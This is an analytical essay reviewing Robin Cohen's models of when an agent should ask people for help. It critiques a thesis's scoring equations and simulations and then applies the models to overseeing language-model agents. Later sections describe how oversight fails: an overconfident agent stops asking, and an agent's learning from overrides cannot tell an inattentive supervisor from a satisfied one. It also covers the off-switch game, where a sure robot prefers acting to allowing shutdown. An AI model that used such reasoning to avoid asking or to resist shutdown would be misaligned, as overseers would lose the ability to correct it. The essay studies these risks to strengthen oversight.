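The thesis is inconsistent about refusals. According to the text, the step in which the program makes a new plan has an expected utility of zero, because nobody has made a decision yet. But the equation for a refusal takes the decision quality of the doctor who just refused and subtracts the waiting and bother costs.

The published scores follow the equation. If refusals were worth nothing, the chain e2-e1-e4-e3 could score at most 0.6 × 165 for e2 agreeing, plus 0.2 × 0.5 × 150 for e2 staying silent and e1 agreeing, plus about 2.4 for the other two doctors. The total would be 116.4 before costs, less than the published 130.1.

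In the model, an expert's refusal therefore counts almost as much as her agreement. In the heart-patient examples, every doctor has an 80% chance of answering, whether yes or no. Before subtracting for waiting and bother, a doctor who nearly always refuses would score as well as an equally skilled one who nearly always agrees. A refusal should instead be worth whatever the new plan is worth after the delay, which isn't zero, since the patient can still get help from someone else.

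If refusals were set to zero, the same doctors would probably rank first in the examples with a highly critical heart patient. But the error could change the ranking when the best doctor is the most likely to refuse.

In another set of examples, the best chain scores 198.4, but the stated settings don't allow a score above 165. No doctor's decision is worth more than that, and the score is an average over possible outcomes minus costs. The results must therefore come from settings or a formula other than the printed ones.

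### The simulations

Jung tested the model in simulations with five patients and either four or six doctors, running each version of the model 100 times. A patient whose criticality rose above 100 before a doctor took over counted as a "problem patient". Jung had originally planned to call them "dead patients".

When the system replanned after a refusal, the most common number of problem patients was four out of five. Without replanning, it was all five. Replanning helped, but it did not solve the problem.

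Part of the reason is that the test was very harsh. The most critical patient started at 90 and, rising 10% per time unit, would pass the threshold of 100 after two units. The next started at 82 and would pass it after three. Waiting for a doctor who didn't reply took five units, so one missed reply at the start was enough to push both patients over.

The evidence for including bother cost is weaker. Jung and Cohen (2010), in *A model for reasoning about interaction with users*, credit the improvements in their simulation to reasoning about bother. In the thesis, however, the most frequent number of problem patients was 4 both with and without bother cost. Jung infers an advantage from the shape of the curves, because the curve without bother cost had a higher peak and leaned further towards large numbers. The results were similar when comparing versions with and without the adjustment for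 expertise. The thesis presents all these results as graphs, without averages or statistical tests, so it's hard to say how big the differences were or whether they might be due to chance.

Jung also used the same table of probabilities to plan whom to ask and to generate the simulated doctors' replies, so the doctors behaved exactly as the plan assumed. Real doctors would surely depart from the table, and the simulations don't show how well the program would work then. They also don't test whether the program finds patients better care, because the count of problem patients depends on how long people wait, not on how well the doctor treats them.

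The simulations also applied no penalty for replanning. Jung notes that replanning would take at least some time in practice, and leaves setting a realistic penalty to future work.

Health professionals described an emergency room's workflow to Jung, but no clinicians tried the system. The abstract of the 2011 article by Cohen and colleagues also reports worked examples and simulations of patient care, but mentions no trial with clinicians.

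## What do these models offer to human oversight of today's agents?

Cohen and her students built their models of when an agent should ask or hand over a decision before language-model agents existed. In these programs, a large language model plans and carries out tasks such as writing software. Her later work is mostly about trust, explanation and machine ethics, and only some of it deals with human control.

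### What Cohen has said about trust and control

In *Towards Provably Moral AI Agents in Bottom-Up Learning Frameworks* (2018), Cohen, Shaw, Stöckel and two colleagues consider how a machine could learn morals from examples. They argue that people shouldn't hold a machine to a higher standard than a human being. Nobody can prove that a person will never do wrong, so they don't require that proof for machines either. With enough examples, a machine could learn moral behaviour with little error, but only if its designers already know roughly what form the right behaviour takes.

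Their machine keeps learning after release. It derives logical statements from its own neural network and checks them for contradictions. If it finds one, it must change or discard a principle. An updated model that passes the internal checks replaces the old one. The design includes a manual check before release, but the paper describes no human approval of later updates.

The machine also uses Bayes' rule to choose whom to learn from. As an invented example, suppose it assigns a 50% probability to someone acting morally. She then does something that, by its model, a moral agent would do 10% of the time and any other agent 60% of the time. Its estimate falls to 0.05 / (0.05 + 0.30), or about 14%, so it gives her example less weight and may eventually ignore her. The agents it learns from can include people, so a machine with bad principles could end up discounting those who might correct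 it. Shaw and colleagues expect the initial training on human examples to keep the machines' morals within the human range.

Two years later, Cohen and another four co-authors turned to users who differ in how much risk they will accept. In their sketch, a person can watch an agent carry out its plan and stop it at any time, though watching takes effort. If she is cautious, the agent should favour a plan it can explain, even if that plan is less efficient. If a plan is too hard to explain, the agent can ask for direction, and she can take manual control or tell it to make a new plan.

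The person can stop the plan without waiting for a question, which comes close to human oversight, the ability of people to notice, correct or stop what an agent does. But the agent also draws conclusions from whether she watches. If she lets several steps go by without looking, it may conclude that she is less worried about risk, when she may just be busy.

Cohen has continued to work on fitting AI systems to their users. In *User-specific explanations of AI systems attuned to psychological profiles*, a 2023 thesis Cohen co-supervised, Chambers tested whether explanations chosen to suit people's neuroticism, extroversion and anxiety about AI matched the ones they preferred. Cohen's graduate course in those years covered trust modelling and explainability, according to the University of Waterloo's *Robin Cohen receives 2024 Excellence in Online Teaching Award* (2025). None of this work sets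 out how people should supervise language-model agents. Applying her models to such agents is an inference that Cohen may not agree with.

### Asking for help and being overseen

An agent can use Fleming and Cohen's rule to decide when to ask for help, but oversight also has to work when the agent sees no need to ask.

Suppose the agent sends the fire brigade towards the damaged bridge without asking anyone. A dispatcher who knows that the bridge is down can call the brigade back only if she has a display that shows the route, a way to stop the brigade and enough time to use it. The rule provides none of these because it only compares asking with not asking.

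The rule covers only the agent's side of a mixed-initiative system. The agent even decides whether to transfer full control. Some of the older systems gave people more ways to oversee the agent. The MIT agents listed their actions for the user to review, and people in the Electric Elves project could forbid particular actions.

An agent's questions help an overseer by showing her what it is unsure about. But if the agent asks nothing, she can't tell whether it is right or confidently wrong.

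### Why ration questions?

People can't check everything, so there is a good case for deciding carefully when to interrupt them. For example, Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, normally asks its user before it runs commands or changes files. Anthropic reported in *Claude Code Auto Mode* (2026) that users approved 93% of these requests.

Most of these requests didn't change what the agent did, so they had no benefit in Fleming and Cohen's sense, though the agent couldn't always have known that beforehand. The other 7% have the same form, and someone who has been clicking "approve" all afternoon may not read them.

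Experienced users seem to supervise agents differently from new users. In *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy in Practice* (2026), Anthropic analysed records of how people used Claude Code. New users let it run without approving individual actions in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users did so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users, where a turn is the work Claude Code does between two messages from the user. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often as people interrupted it.

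So people who approve fewer steps in advance may still be paying attention. But these observations come from one company's product, and people who keep using a coding agent may differ from those who give up on it. The figures also don't measure how many serious mistakes users caught, since a user may interrupt because the program is slow or because she has changed her mind.

There is better evidence that questions improve the work. In *Interactive Agents to Overcome Ambiguity in Software Engineering*, Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues (2025) took reports of software problems from a standard benchmark and removed important details. Agents then tried to fix the problems from the vague report alone or with a simulated user who could answer questions using the full version. Interaction improved performance by up to 74%. But the models were poor at telling vague reports from complete ones, so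 they couldn't be relied on to ask when necessary.

The models in that experiment are now far behind the best ones, which may recognise vague instructions more reliably. Because the simulated user was also a language model and didn't tire of questions, the experiment measured the benefit of asking in Fleming and Cohen's rule but not the bother cost.

In *CollabLLM*, Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025) trained a language model to choose replies for their effect on the whole conversation. Its reward counted success at the task and subtracted a penalty for the amount of text exchanged, much like subtracting the bother of an interaction from its benefit. In a study with 201 people, the trained model raised satisfaction by 17.6% and cut time spent by 10.4%. The penalty is the same for everyone, whereas Cohen's models try to estimate how much a question would bother a particular person at a particular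 moment.

### An agent that is sure of the bridge

The main objection to relying on these models for oversight is that the agent estimates the value of its own supervision. If its estimates are wrong, it may not ask the question that would reveal the mistake.

In the fire-brigade example, with the same invented values, the actual probability that the bridge is sound is 0.6, but the agent believes it is 0.95. The user is willing to help, and asking her has a bother cost of about 5.8.

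| | By the agent's belief | By the true probability |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the bridge is sound | 0.95 | 0.6 |
| Expected utility without asking | 96 | 68 |
| Expected utility with an answer | 98 | 84 |
| Benefit of asking (she replies 75% of the time) | 1.5 | 12 |
| Benefit minus bother cost | −4.3 | 6.2 |

The agent estimates that asking would bring a benefit of only 1.5, so it stays silent, although the net gain would be about 6. In 100 such fires, it expects the brigade to reach a collapsed bridge 5 times, but this will happen about 40 times. Asking would prevent about 30 of those wasted trips.

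A smaller overestimate could also make the agent go wrong, because it stops asking once its estimate rises above about 0.81. A designer could make it ask at 0.95 by cutting the bother weight to about a quarter, but then it would also bother people whenever an estimate of 0.95 is correct.

The rule also assumes that the agent's utilities match the user's. Suppose the agent has the right probability, 0.6, but its utilities reflect only how soon the brigade reaches the fire. The commander also cares about the crew, so she values sending them onto an unsound bridge at −100, not 20. By her values, the bridge route is worth 0.6 × 100 − 0.4 × 100 = 20, so she would take the longer route, worth 60.

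The agent still puts the benefit of asking at 12, but by her values it is 0.75 × (84 − 20) = 48, four times as much. If she doesn't reply, the agent will send the crew over the bridge against her wishes. Asking her whether the bridge is sound won't reveal that she and the agent disagree about the danger.

An agent and the person it acts for may agree about every outcome but differ in their attitudes to risk. *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (2024) raises the question of which attitudes to risk should guide agents that act with little supervision. With the original values, a cautious commander might prefer the longer route, worth a certain 60, to a gamble that averages 68, but an agent that maximises expected utility would take the gamble for her.

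### Learning from overrides

One reply is to let the agent learn from what people do when it gets things wrong. Basich, Svegliato and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Optimize Autonomy in Competence-Aware Systems*, describe an agent that chooses both an action and how independently to carry it out. Their main example has four levels of autonomy:

| Level | What the person does | Feedback to the agent |
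|---|---|---|
| No autonomy | Performs the action | None |
| Verified | Decides beforehand whether to allow it | Approval or disapproval |
| Supervised | Watches and can take over | Override or no feedback |
| Unsupervised | Nothing | None |

The agent records the feedback and learns to predict it. It then plans how to reach its goal with the least effort, including the effort people spend helping it.

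Suppose approving a bridge crossing takes the dispatcher 3 units of effort, while supervising it takes 1 unit for watching and 10 more if she has to take over. (These numbers are invented, and they leave out the journey itself.) Supervision takes less effort on average as long as she overrides fewer than 20% of crossings. If she has overridden 8 of the last 20, the expected effort of supervision is 1 + 0.4 × 10 = 5, so the agent should go back to asking for approval. It can reach this conclusion even if it still rates the bridges as sound, because it is predicting her response.

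The agent must also get a person's permission before it tries a level of autonomy that its current limits rule out. Basich and colleagues suggest setting tighter limits at the start where failure would have serious consequences, though limits that are too tight can keep the agent from finding the best level of autonomy.

Basich, Svegliato and colleagues (2022), in *Competence-Aware Systems*, add that the agent can obey a limit without knowing the reason for it. A robot may not be able to detect black ice on a pavement, but a person who knows about the ice can forbid the robot to go out alone. This partly answers the objection about the bridge, because a person's limit can cover a risk that the agent can't perceive and so leaves out of its calculation. They tested the approach in simulations and, in a preliminary way, on a prototype self-driving car.

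However, the agent needs somebody to notice its mistakes. At the supervised level, a dispatcher who is looking at another screen gives the same feedback as one who is satisfied, because neither overrides the agent. At the unsupervised level, the agent gets no human feedback, so if conditions change after its promotion, it has no overrides to learn from. Rare disasters are also hard to learn about this way, since a city may not have 20 damaged bridges in a century.

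### The off-switch game

Another reply is to make the agent unsure about what people want. In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2017) imagine a robot that can take an action, switch itself off, or wait and let a person decide whether to switch it off. The robot tries to do what is best for the person but doesn't know how much she values the action.

In another invented example, the robot thinks there is a 70% chance that the action is worth 40 to her and a 30% chance that it is worth −60. Acting at once has an expected utility of 0.7 × 40 − 0.3 × 60 = 10, and switching off is worth 0. If the robot waits and she always makes the right choice, she will allow the action when it is worth 40 and stop it otherwise, so waiting has an expected utility of 0.7 × 40 = 28.

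If the person always chooses correctly, the robot never does worse by letting her decide. It does better if it is unsure whether the action would be good or bad for her, so it then has an incentive of its own to let her keep control of the off switch.

This reason weakens as the robot becomes more certain. If it were sure that the action was worth 40, waiting would gain nothing. And if people make mistakes, waiting can look worse than acting. Suppose she makes the wrong choice 10% of the time:

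| Robot's estimate that the action is good | Acting at once | Waiting for her decision |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 10.0 | 23.4 |
| 0.95 | 35.0 | 33.9 |

At 0.95 the robot prefers to act, but if the true figure is 0.7, it is making the same kind of mistake as the agent at the bridge. The simple game also leaves out the demand on her attention, which Fleming and Cohen include in their rule as a bother cost. Subtracting a bother cost of 5.8 from the value of waiting would leave waiting ahead at 0.7 but put it further behind at 0.95.

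The game addresses the problem of mismatched utilities because the robot treats the person's values as something it has to find out. But its designers still have to give it a sensible range of possible values to start with. If they never considered that she might care about the crew, the robot won't be uncertain about whether she does.

### Rules that don't depend on the agent's estimate

A fixed rule can require an agent to get approval for certain actions or to stop on command, whatever benefit the agent estimates. In September 2026 Microsoft published a draft code of conduct for its own AI models, which THE Journal described in *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (2026). The draft ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task. It requires models to accept shutdown, and to fail a task if they could only finish it by working around the rules.

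In the bridge example, a rule could require the agent to ask before it sends anyone across after an earthquake, even when it is 95% sure. This gains about 6.2 each time the true probability is 0.6 and loses about 4.3 each time it is 0.95. If those are the only two possibilities, the rule brings a net gain when the agent is overconfident in more than about 41% of such cases.

A fixed approval rule would be worthwhile at a much lower rate of overconfidence if the stakes were higher, so it is most attractive for actions that could do serious or irreversible harm. For small matters such as filing e-mail, it would mostly waste people's time, and a calculation like Fleming and Cohen's seems a better fit.

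Someone has to list the actions that need approval, and the list will miss some dangerous ones. An approval rule also works only if the person reads the request and knows enough to judge it. If she doesn't know the state of the bridge, making the agent ask her achieves nothing. A shutdown rule doesn't require the agent to ask, but somebody has to notice the problem in time to order the shutdown.

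The agent must also follow the rule. When Microsoft published its draft, it had not yet used it in training, and it planned for a revised version to guide development from 2027. Writing that a model must accept shutdown is much easier than training one that reliably does, so developers would still need to test whether the model accepts shutdown.
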